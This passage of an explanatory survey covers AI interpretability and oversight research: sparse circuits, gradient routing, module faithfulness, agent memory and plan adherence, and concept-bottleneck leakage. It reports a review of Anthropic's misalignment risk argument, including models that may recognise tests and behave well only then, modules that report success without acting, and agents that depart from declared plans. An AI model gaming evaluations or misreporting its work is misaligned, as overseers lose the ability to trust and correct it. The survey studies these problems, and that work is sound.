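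A circuit for closing nested lists was a harder test. It estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets would give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a nested list with too few brackets if the list was long enough. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers had used an explanation of the network's internals to predict a mistake in a situation they hadn't yet tried, which is what an overseer would want from inspection. They interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took roughly a day's work.

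Small circuits can still be misleading. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori replicated the main results but also presented evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computations. Once everything around it is frozen, a circuit might do the task differently from the full model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing components at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

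Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description could predict when a single weight matters, across all the kinds of text a model was trained on. They did not choose particular tasks to study. Their program sets one weight to zero and finds the tokens whose predictions change most. A language model then proposes small Python functions that pick out those places, for example "the previous token is a quotation mark". The program keeps the best function and tests it on new text.

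The score has two parts. Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the function applies brings the loss down to 2.002, that recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only on the rest of the text brings the loss down to 2.009, that recovers 10%. The function passes if the first figure is at least 75% and the second is at most 25%. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, which excludes functions that would pass by covering nearly everything.

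| Model | Nonzero weights with a description that held up on new text |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python code) | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (simple stories) | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (simple stories) | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model (general text) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable short description more than sixfold, which is good evidence that it helps people interpret a network. But at least 85% of the sparse model's nonzero weights still lack such a description, and describing when a weight matters doesn't explain what it contributes.

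Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and they consider the sparse models unlikely ever to reach the frontier. By Sutton's reasoning, dense networks will outperform such models, just as they outperform hand-designed ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* is more hopeful, because larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and interpretability. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

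Researchers have suggested using a sparse model to study a dense one instead of replacing it. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to carry the change over, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Developers might one day train such a companion model only on an important behaviour, such as deception, which would take a fraction of the work of explaining the whole network.

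Sparse training makes a function compact without determining where in the network it will form. A modular training loss gives developers more influence over that. They divide the neurons into groups and penalise connections between groups:

total loss = task loss + λ × total strength of connections between groups.

A connection between two groups then remains after training only if it reduces the task loss by more than the penalty. This encourages separate parts, but training still determines what each part does.

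Gradient routing goes further by assigning chosen skills to chosen parts. Ordinary training uses each example to adjust every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, which is given by the gradient. With routing, the developer decides which examples may change which parameters:

change in parameter i = −η × m(i, x) × gradient for parameter i.

Here η is the step size, and m(i, x) is 1 if example x may change parameter i and 0 if it may not. The developer of a booking network could let examples of payments change only one group of neurons, then delete that group and check that the network can no longer make payments. If it still can, it has also learned the skill elsewhere, perhaps from examples that nobody had marked as payments. This gives the developer a way to look for the skill and test where it is without writing the payment procedure.

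### How far people can rely on inspection now

Researchers in the field don't claim that these methods are enough to make a model safe. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. They also warn that understanding part of a model can give people false confidence in it.

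Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates the problem. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. It claims, among other things, that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would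 detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report no redactions and no changes to their conclusions. They judged the whole argument, which also draws on behavioural tests and monitoring of how the models are used, so their doubts don't show how well circuit tracing works. Still, a company that helped develop circuit tracing could not convince outside reviewers that its models had no dangerous aims.

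Limited capability is also a poor long-term basis for reassurance, since developers are working to remove the limits. Anthropic acknowledges in its report's limitations that capabilities may change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass behavioural evaluations, so a reliable view of its internals would be most useful in that case.

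### Whether designed modules offer a better guarantee

Defenders of modules reply that an explanation found after training is only partial, and nothing guarantees that the network will keep working as it describes. A booking network's preference for one rail operator could lie in the unexplained part of an attribution graph, in the attention patterns, or in a feature that activates only on untested prompts. If the developer retrains the network, researchers may have to find its features again. By contrast, the owner of a modular assistant knows where the deadline is recorded before and after every update.

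But knowing where the deadline is recorded doesn't show that the assistant uses it. The models that Somov and colleagues tested often failed to follow edits to their records. A labelled feature that researchers have tested by intervention is better evidence about a system than a module with an untested label.

Designers can, however, verify restrictions on what a module receives without interpreting anything. For example, they can check the connections to confirm that a selector never receives the booking site's page. Inspecting a single network after training can't provide the same assurance, because researchers who fail to find an influence can't conclude that it is absent. Testing modules also takes less work, since the tester can edit a line of text without first training a transcoder.

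Developers don't have to choose one approach for the whole system, because most modules in current agents are language models. If an owner suspects that the planner's wording contains a hidden preference for one operator, a researcher with access to the planner's activations could look for a feature that represents the operator, suppress it while the planner writes, and see which words change. The owner then wouldn't have to guess which phrases to test.

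## Do modules do the work their labels describe?

A module may not do what its label says, or it may do so but have no effect because later steps ignore its output. For example, the ticket assistant's planner might enter the latest departure time in the field for latest arrival. Or it might enter the correct arrival time in a field that the selector never uses, in which case the record doesn't explain the booking. A tester can detect a mislabelled module by comparing its output with what a person would expect from the label. To detect an ignored module, the tester needs to run an intervention test on its output.

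### Correct answers from mislabelled modules

In 2020, Subramanian and colleagues showed that a neural module network can answer correctly while its modules do the wrong jobs. In the program *count(filter[black](find[dogs]))*, *find* should mark every dog and *filter* should then keep the black ones. Training on final answers doesn't enforce that division, because *find* can mark only the black dogs and leave *filter* with nothing to do. Suppose the network has to judge the sentence "There is one black dog", and the picture contains a black dog, a brown dog and a chair:

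| Step | Black dog | Brown dog | Chair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *find*, working as labelled | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.90 |
| *find*, also doing the work of *filter* | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| *filter*, in both cases | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The network counts one black dog either way and correctly accepts the sentence. But anyone who read the second version's *find* output would conclude the picture contained only one dog. They would also struggle to trace a wrong answer to the module that caused it.

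To measure how often this happens, experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected in 536 examples. The researchers counted a box as selected if the module gave it a probability above 0.5. They scored each network's faithfulness from 0 to 1, combining the share of selected boxes that were correct with the share of correct boxes that the modules selected. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the object detector didn't always propose a suitable box. Every network received the correct program, so mistakes in translating the sentence couldn't lower its score.

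| Version of the network | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| *count* can see the boxes' visual features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| *count* only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| *count* also discounts overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with *find* and *filter* trained on labelled boxes first | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with each module also limited to its own words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

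The most accurate version was also the least faithful. Its *count* module is expressive enough to recognise black dogs from the visual features by itself. Once it can do that, a mistake by *find* no longer makes the answer wrong, so training does little to correct the mistake. In one example, *find* gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the network still counted three objects correctly. A *count* module that only adds up probabilities can't compensate in this way, so training can fix a wrong total only by changing what *find* and *filter* produce.

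The last row of the table addresses a subtler problem. *Find* receives the word "dogs", but a language network's representation of a word also reflects the words around it, so the representation of "dogs" may include "black". In one picture, *find* missed every llama, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and the module was searching for llamas that were eating. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the other words before computing the representation, *find* selected the llamas.

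Together, the changes raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by a modest 2.5 percentage points. Faithfulness was still far below the ceiling of 0.89, and the modules were much less reliable for rare objects. *Find* scored 0.71 on dogs, which are common in the data, and 0.05 on safety pins. An overseer who checked *Find* on a few pictures of dogs would greatly overestimate its reliability.

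Supervision worked better on questions about text. When the researchers added training labels for the modules that pick out numbers and dates, the average error over all modules fell from 11.2 to 6.5, and answer quality rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. *Find* had no training labels of its own, but its error also fell, from 13.7 to 7.6. When the researchers removed the modules for sorting and comparing, the average error rose to 8.4. *Find* then had to pick out the longest touchdown instead of marking all of them, which is work its label doesn't describe.

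The evidence is mixed on whether faithful modules cope better with new kinds of question. If they did, developers would have a commercial reason to build them. On text, supervised modules did far better when the training covered only maximums and the test required minimums, with scores of 78.3 against 32.3. On images, the least faithful network tended to generalise best. A developer who selects networks by accuracy alone therefore can't expect to get modules that match their labels.

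### Symbols that satisfy the rules but have the wrong meaning

Restricting the *count* module helped because it could no longer make up for other modules' mistakes. Logic-constrained systems restrict the last step completely by using fixed rules instead of learned ones. Even so, they can get accurate answers from symbols that don't mean what their names suggest. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

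One of their examples is a system that learns to read handwritten digits from two sums. The training data give the totals but not the digits: a 4 and a 5 make 9, and a 3 and a 2 make 5. A network that confuses 4 with 5, and 2 with 3, gets both totals right:

| Images | Correct reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 (training) | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| 3 and 2 (training) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
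| 4 and 2 (new) | 4 + 2 = 6 | 5 + 3 = 8 |

The addition rule is correct, the data contain no errors, and the network gets every training sum right. Its misreading of the digits produces no wrong answers until it is given a new combination.

Marconato and colleagues give a formula for the number of shortcuts. Let g be the correct symbols for a training example, α(g) the symbols that the network reads instead, and β the rule that turns symbols into an answer. Then

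number of shortcuts = (number of readings α for which β(α(g)) = β(g) on every training example) − 1.

The formula subtracts one because the correct reading also satisfies the condition. In the example, the network can read the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9, as long as it reads the 5 as whatever brings the total to 9. That gives 10 possibilities. It can read the 3 as any digit from 0 to 5, which gives six choices for the second sum. Of the 60 combinations, 59 are shortcuts.

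Extra sums can rule out wrong readings, but how many they rule out depends on the sums. Adding "4 and 2 make 6" leaves six possible readings, five of them wrong. Adding "4 and 4 make 8" and "2 and 2 make 4" leaves only the correct one, because a network that reads every 4 the same way can get a total of 8 only by reading it as a 4. The other two digits then follow from the original sums. Labelling a single 4 and a single 2 would also leave only the correct reading.

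Marconato and colleagues review a more general result that also depends on doubled digits, for systems in which one network reads each image separately. If the rule gives a different answer for every doubled symbol, the network will learn the right symbols given enough training examples. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different totals. A rule that only checks whether two binary digits differ doesn't meet it, because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1. A network could swap 0 and 1 everywhere and still get every answer right, so more data wouldn't correct the swap.

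The number of shortcuts also depends on how the network reads its input. If it reads both binary digits at once, it can treat each pair as a separate case. It can read each of the two matching pairs as either matching pair, which gives four possibilities. The two pairs with different digits also give four. Of the 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each digit separately and in the same way, the only remaining shortcut is to swap 0 and 1. Designers can therefore remove many shortcuts by restricting what the network can learn, without labelling anything.

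If the formula gives zero, a network that fits the answers perfectly must have learned the intended symbols. This guarantee assumes unlimited data, and it applies to systems such as DeepProbLog, which can't make an answer more probable by spreading probability over symbols that lead to different answers. Marconato and colleagues also describe a 2026 test by Takemura and co-authors, which checks whether swapping two symbols would leave every training answer correct. If it would, the task has a shortcut. The two sums fail this test because swapping 4 and 5 changes neither total. A task that passes may still have shortcuts.

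Some rules allow shortcuts no matter how varied the examples are. The car must stop for both pedestrians and red lights, so its network can confuse the two and still act correctly. It may then stop for a pedestrian and report a red light as the reason. If an engineer moves a network with this confusion to an ambulance, whose rules let it cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. Its rules are correct and anyone can read them, but one of the symbols they use has the wrong meaning.

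Direct labels for pedestrians and red lights would separate the two symbols, and a second training task in which they lead to different actions could too. But labels are expensive, and Marconato and colleagues consider preventing shortcuts without them an open problem. They also point out that shortcuts do no harm if a user only wants accurate answers on familiar data. Shortcuts harm people who read the symbols or reuse them elsewhere, and those people can't detect the problem from the system's accuracy.

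### An audit of 25 named modules

Subramanian and colleagues' modules affected the answer, but most modules in the open-source agent system that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* did not. That system surrounds a language model with 25 modules named after ideas in cognitive science, such as "theory of mind", "causal reasoning" and "global workspace", and its documentation presents them as capabilities.

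For each module, the auditors asked what it computes, whether that is a real algorithm, whether the result reaches the system's output, and what side effects it has. They counted a result as reaching the output only if it influenced the content the system returned or the steps it took. In 18 of the 25 modules, the computed value never reached any output. Four others contributed only decorative text or unused metadata. Two did some real work, but the program discarded it or reported success without acting. The last module ended by calling the language model, but the call included none of the seven results the module had prepared for it. No module affected which steps the system took.

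The audit found modules that don't do the work their labels describe, and one that could but is never used. The global workspace is named after a theory in which the contents of different modules compete for attention and the winner becomes available to all. The module with that name never reads any contents, and it produced the same "consciousness score", 0.3867, for 200 different inputs. The causal reasoning module infers which of two things causes the other from the sign of their correlation. It was right half the time on a balanced test, no better than guessing. The module for competition between demands on attention contains a real method for dividing up resources, but nothing in the working system calls it.

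Ordinary monitoring would miss many of these faults because the code still runs. For example, the program calls a module that is supposed to balance two "hemispheres", but the module returned 0.5 for all five settings the auditors tried. A log would show an active module with a plausible output. An overseer would have to vary the input or trace the value through the code to discover that the module does nothing.

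The auditors wrote down their predictions and then ran experiments on 11 of the modules. None of the results contradicted what they had concluded from reading the code. They also repaired two modules to check that their method could distinguish a broken mechanism from a label with no mechanism behind it. One was a "least-action planner", which searches for a sequence of steps that leads to a goal. As shipped, it solved one of 36 test tasks. The auditors predicted that fixing four defects would be enough, but the planner then solved only 23. After they found and fixed a fifth defect, it solved all 36.

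The repaired planner worked, but its full name was still misleading. "Least action" refers to a quantity that the planner should minimise, but its search never uses that quantity, and the auditors did not fix this. A test of task success can't reveal the mismatch, just as the accuracy of a neural module network doesn't reveal what its *find* module is doing.

The second repair involved a controller that computed a set of adjustments but never used them, so changing them left the output bit-for-bit identical. When the auditors made the controller use the adjustments, its error fell by 52% in a single run on a task they had chosen to suit the mechanism. They also wrote the planner's 36 tasks, so the two repairs show that the mechanisms can work, but not that they are better than alternatives.

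The audit is also weak evidence about agent systems in general. Chen and colleagues examined one repository and didn't choose it as a representative sample. They gave a second system, with 41 claimed modules, only a shallow check and ran experiments on one of them. That module contained real mathematics for measuring how integrated a system is and a sound test for ruling out chance. But the program never ran the test because a lookup table was missing an entry, so it classified random noise as integrated. In the main audit, language models did the first reading of the code, and nobody measured how consistently they judged. The models' verdicts cite line numbers, so others can check them, but 14 of the 25 rest on reading alone. The study shows that a module's code can completely fail to do what its label describes, but how often this happens in widely used agents is unknown.

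### Memories that agents retrieve but don't use

A stored memory in a modular LLM agent can be accurate and reach the model's prompt, yet have little effect on what the agent does. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in four systems that save their experience and reuse it in later tasks. The systems store raw records, which are step-by-step transcripts of earlier successes. They also store summaries, which are short pieces of advice that a language model has drawn from earlier attempts, such as looking up a person's exact name when search results conflict.

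The researchers damaged one kind of memory at a time and measured how often the agent still succeeded. They shuffled the steps in raw records or substituted records from unrelated tasks. They scrambled parts of the summaries, replaced them with irrelevant statements, or filled the space with meaningless symbols. In one test, agents using the model Qwen3-235B performed household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation:

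| Memory given to the agents | Success |
|---|---|
| Intact | 78.4% |
| Raw example records from unrelated tasks | 47.8% |
| Summaries replaced by meaningless symbols | 77.6% |

The pattern held across most of the models and tasks, including newer models such as GPT-5.2. It also appeared in the one system of the four that stores only summaries, so raw records overshadowing the summaries can't be the whole explanation. Removing that system's summaries lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks, but scrambling them or replacing them with symbols made little difference. The agents seemed to benefit more from having a block of advice in the prompt than from the content of the advice.

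This complicates oversight, because a busy owner would prefer to read the summaries. A page of lessons takes a few minutes to check, whereas a library of transcripts could take days. But if the agent depends on the transcripts, correcting a bad lesson may not change the agent's behavior.

Zhao and colleagues found several reasons for the weak effect. Many summaries were too vague to guide a particular action. By one measure, the summaries had little influence on the output, while the task in progress had a lot. On general-knowledge questions, damaging either kind of memory often had little effect, probably because the models could already answer without it.

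Average success rates can also hide changes in behaviour, because a damaged summary may help on some tasks and hurt on others. Zhao and colleagues describe agents that got bad results by following their summaries. In one shopping task, an agent used a stored tip about incomplete search results and told the user that it had found no Anker chargers. Without the summaries, it found several. So summaries sometimes change what an agent does, and a small change in average success doesn't mean that an owner can safely ignore them.

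A second study, *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026), gives agents a stronger reason to use their memory. Its tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance depend on a fact from an earlier session, such as an agreed refund. Agents without memory failed almost every time because they had no other way to learn the fact. In the hardest version, the user changes the fact before the agent needs it, and only the latest value counts as correct.

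One of the memory systems stores past sessions and retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the current task. When GPT-4.1 mini used it on the hardest tasks, the prompt contained the latest value in 55 episodes. An automatic check looked for that value in the agent's actions and counted it as used in 30 of those episodes and ignored in the other 25, or 45%. That figure is an upper bound because the check sometimes missed a value that the agent had written in a different format. A person reviewed a sample of 100 episodes and agreed with the check on 93. In the other seven, the check had wrongly counted the value as ignored.

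Part of the problem was that retrieval often returned the old value along with the new one. If the traveller first asks to arrive before 12:00 and later changes this to 15:00, the ticket assistant's prompt may include both notes with nothing to show which is current. Memories that overwrite old values did much better. Across three models, agents completed 70% to 100% of the hardest tasks in each domain with a store of facts that replaces outdated entries, 80% to 100% with a summary that a language model rewrites after each session, and 30% to 95% with retrieval.

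Mishra and Mishra tested a different kind of content from Zhao and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Mishra and Mishra's summaries contained specific facts that the agent couldn't get elsewhere, so an agent that completed the task must have used them. The summaries that Zhao and colleagues damaged mostly gave general advice that a capable model could do without. An owner can therefore expect "the traveller needs to arrive before 15:00" to affect a booking more reliably than "check arrival times carefully".

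An agent may also have a good reason not to act on a memory. When Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 a full transcript of the earlier sessions, it completed only 75% of one set of tasks, while the three models in the main study completed all of them. It quoted the correct refund in its replies but declined to pay it, because the only evidence that anyone had approved the amount was its own earlier messages. A test that checks only actions would record this as an ignored memory, even though the agent had read the memory correctly and may have been as cautious as its owner wants.

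### Plans in the prompt and plans in the program

The same question applies to plans, which matter more than memories to an overseer who wants to know what an agent will do next. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to choose one of four kinds of plan and then write one. A predefined plan stays fixed from the start, a sequential plan changes after each step, a hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals, and a search plan consists of several candidates.

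In one condition, the researchers put the plan into the prompt of an ordinary agent that chooses one action at a time. A rule-based program then checked whether the agent had carried out the steps in the declared order. Additional actions between steps were allowed, but skipping a step counted as a failure. The table gives the share of runs that preserved the plan:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
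|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

In ten of the twelve cases, agents preserved the plan less than half the time. They preserved longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, the three models preserved 36% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. An overseer would most want to rely on a plan for long tasks, since more can go wrong after the overseer reads it.

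These percentages are rough. The researchers compared the checking program with two people on 100 ALFWorld runs, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The program scored 0.31 and 0.34 against the two people, who scored only 0.35 against each other. Even careful readers often disagree about whether an agent has followed its plan, which itself makes oversight harder.

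In another condition, the researchers enforced the plan in code. The model still chose a way of planning, but a program then ran the task through a matching procedure. For a hierarchical plan, for instance, the program takes the subgoals in order and sends each one to a separate model call. The agent can't skip a subgoal and move on to the next, because the program decides what comes next. The researchers also ran every task through each of the four procedures, whatever the model had chosen. With DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, the results were:

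| How the agent used a plan | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No plan | 0.44 |
| Plan in the prompt | 0.48 |
| Predefined plan, enforced | 0.56 |
| Sequential plan, enforced | 0.63 |
| Hierarchical plan, enforced | 0.84 |
| Search, enforced | 0.92 |
| Model's own choice of the four, enforced | 0.72 |

Enforcement explains only part of the rise from 0.48 to 0.92. The search procedure carries out several candidate plans and has a language model pick the best result, so it gets more than one attempt at each task. To account for this, the researchers gave the agent without a plan three attempts and the same kind of judge. Search still scored 0.12 to 0.38 higher on ALFWorld, depending on the model. The researchers also had to try all four procedures to learn that search was the best. The rise from 0.48 to 0.72 is probably the fairest estimate of the effect of enforcement, because the model chose its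 own way of planning in both conditions. However, some of the plans it chose were search plans, which get extra attempts.

Search is also better suited to simulations than to the real world. An agent in a simulated kitchen can try three plans and keep the best outcome, but a ticket-buying assistant that carried out three plans would buy three tickets. For actions that can't be undone, the results for the other procedures are a better guide.

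The benefit also varied by task. On software repairs, DeepSeek-V4 scored 0.36 with a plan in the prompt and 0.44 with an enforced hierarchical plan. On WebArena, it scored 0.47 with a plan in the prompt and 0.46 when it chose a procedure that was then enforced.

A plan written in a prompt changes the probabilities of the model's next words, but so does everything else in the prompt, and nothing prevents the model from departing from the plan. A program that controls execution, by contrast, determines which call happens next and what information that call receives. An overseer who reads "compare arrival times, then fares, then pay" in the ticket assistant's prompt can only predict that the assistant will follow that order, whereas if the program makes those three calls in that order, the overseer knows the order will hold on every run.

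The fact covers only the order of the calls. Within the first call, the model might compare departure times instead, and the program would still move on to fares. Each call is a labeled module, so a tester still has to check what it computes. For example, a model's choice of planning method is supposed to fit the task, but when Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, the expected success rate stayed about the same. The models chose some methods more often than others, but showed no reliable sign of matching the method to the task.

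How well a plan reads barely predicts whether it will succeed. A language model graded the ALFWorld plans, and the correlations between its grades and task completion were no higher than 0.18. DeepSeek-V4's search plans received lower grades than its sequential plans but succeeded far more often.

Enforcing a plan's order doesn't ensure that the agent finishes it, either. The agents had a limited number of actions, and DeepSeek-V4 completed every step of its hierarchical plans in only 37% of ALFWorld tasks but achieved the goal in 84%, so many runs succeeded with part of the plan undone. If an agent buying a ticket missed the step "ask the owner before paying", the purchase could still count as a success. To protect a step like that, the designer has to block the payment call until the program has received the owner's answer.

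## Does information get past the readable interfaces?

Even when a module does what its label says and later steps use its output, that output can carry information a reader can't see. This leakage is hard to measure in free text because there is no full list of what a sentence should convey. It is easier to study in concept bottleneck models, which predict an answer from scores for named concepts. Researchers know the true value of every concept in the test data, so they can check whether the scores carry information beyond those values.

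### A second message in a concept score

Suppose a traveller accepts an offer only if the ticket is refundable and the train has room for a large suitcase. The model has a concept for "refundable" but none for luggage, although the picture of the offer shows the luggage racks. Because training rewards correct answers, the first network learns to give refundable tickets a score of 0.64 when the suitcase will fit and 0.61 when it won't. The second stage learns to compute

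s = 200 × (score − 0.625),

and 1/(1 + e^−s) turns s into a probability. A score of 0.64 gives s = 3 and a 95% chance of acceptance, while 0.61 gives s = −3 and a 5% chance.

The owner reads both scores as "probably refundable", which is correct both times. The scores would also pass a standard accuracy check, which counts any score above 0.5 as a yes. The second stage has no access to the picture, so the information about luggage reaches it only through the interface, in the second decimal place of the scores.

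Corrections also stop working, because entering a true fact can turn a right prediction into a wrong one. If the owner confirms that a ticket is refundable and changes 0.61 to 1, s jumps to 75 and the model predicts with certainty that the traveller will accept, even though the suitcase won't fit.

These are "soft" scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1. A model with "hard" concepts passes on only yes or no, so both scores become 1 and the second stage can't tell the two trains apart. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues also train the two stages of their hard models separately, so the first network isn't trained to produce scores that help the second. They treat leakage in these models as zero.

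Rounding each concept to yes or no may not stop the leakage. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which yes-or-no concepts also leaked, though less than soft ones. If the two stages train together, the first network could mark a refundable ticket as non-refundable whenever the suitcase won't fit. An accuracy check could at least catch that signal, because the concept would be wrong.

### Measuring the leak

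Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as the information that the scores give about the answer beyond what the true concepts already give:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here y is the answer, c the true concepts, ĉ the model's scores, and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Suppose half of the refundable offers have room for the suitcase. Someone who knows only that a ticket is refundable has one bit of uncertainty about whether the traveller will accept. Seeing the score, 0.61 or 0.64, removes that uncertainty, so the leakage for these offers is one bit. With hard concepts that are always correct, the leakage would be zero.

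Makonnen and colleagues estimate this quantity by training two classifiers. One predicts the answer from the true concepts alone, and the other predicts it from the true concepts and the scores together. They tested the method mostly on artificial data with known amounts of planted leakage, and the estimates generally fell when they planted less. A few estimates on small datasets were negative, even though an amount of information cannot be negative.

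Parisini and colleagues use a related measure, which compares how much each score reveals about the answer with how much its true label does. They also showed why ordinary accuracy figures are a poor guide. They picked pairs of models with almost identical accuracy, replaced every score with the concept's true value, and measured how far each model then fell short of a second stage trained directly on the true concepts:

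| Test data | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Shortfall, less leaky model | Shortfall, leakier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table of numbers | 99.3% and 99.5% | 99.0% and 99.1% | 0 points | 30.1 points |
| Pictures of flat shapes | 99.3% and 99.2% | 96.5% in both | 0 points | 13.9 points |
| Pictures of solid shapes | 100% in both | 100% in both | 0 points | 67.4 points |

In the last row, both models already had every concept right, so the "corrections" only replaced values such as 0.64 with 1, without changing any yes to a no. One of the models still lost two-thirds of its accuracy. Across eight datasets, including photographs of birds and skin lesions, models with more leakage also tended to respond worse to correction, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

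Parisini and colleagues then looked for causes of leakage. Giving the concept loss more weight in training reduced leakage but never removed it. An incomplete list of concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 groups of models. A second stage too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine. The first network then had to do some of the second stage's work and pass on the result in the scores.

One example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts covers. The model may learn to store evidence of spread in its score for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to grade.

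### Why the bottleneck doesn't hold information back

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires each score to contain enough information to recover its concept, but doesn't require it to exclude other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire image in its decimal places and still satisfy the loss. On this view, leakage results from the usual training method rather than from faults in particular models.

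Their remedy, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, adds a third penalty. For yes-or-no concepts it amounts to

total loss = task loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²,

where zⱼ is the number that the model passes on for concept j, and tⱼ is a fixed target of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The weights β and γ set the strength of the two penalties. The model also adds random noise to each zⱼ, with a typical size of 1. In the ticket model, every refundable ticket would get a number near 3, and the noise would swamp a difference such as 3.01 against 3.04.

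One experiment shows how little an ordinary concept bottleneck restricts the information that passes through it. The model had to name the shape of an object in a computer-generated picture, but the only named concepts were colour and size, which reveal almost nothing about shape. An ordinary bottleneck still named the shape correctly every time. With a strong penalty, accuracy fell to 30%, not much better than guessing among four shapes. With a weak penalty, it stayed at 100%, so designers have to test whether the penalty they added has stopped the leak.

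The remedy lowers accuracy less when the concepts are informative, but it also works less well. On three sets of photographs, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points compared with an ordinary bottleneck. On one of them, CIFAR-10, the model's numbers reduced uncertainty about attributes missing from the concept list by 18.5% without the penalty and 17.6% with it. Almudévar and colleagues concede that removing all surplus information from varied pictures remains difficult.

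### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and designers can't foresee every concept future tasks will need. If the answer depends on something the list omits, a model that uses only the listed concepts must get some answers wrong. Few people will use a model that is much less accurate than the alternatives, however readable it is.

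Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. The extra information must make up for what the named concepts miss, and the information about each named concept must stay in the part of the model that a correction changes. The ticket model could meet both by passing on a second, unnamed number u, close to 1 when the suitcase fits and close to 0 when it doesn't:

s = −9 + 6 × (refundable) + 6 × u.

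If the network misreads a refundable ticket on a roomy train as non-refundable, s is −3 and the chance of acceptance is 5%. When the owner corrects the concept to 1, s rises to 3 and the chance rises to 95%. On a train without room, the same correction raises s only from −9 to −3, and the model still correctly predicts a refusal. Corrections work in both cases because they do not change u. But when the traveller refuses a refundable ticket, the owner sees no named reason for the refusal.

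To encourage this arrangement, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss that penalises wrong answers given after every concept has been set to its true value. The main experiment used photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 of the 112 available concepts, such as wing colour. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with the extra loss and 500 unnamed numbers beside its 22 concept scores identified 73.3%. It predicted the concepts almost as well as the first model and improved further as the experimenters corrected its scores.

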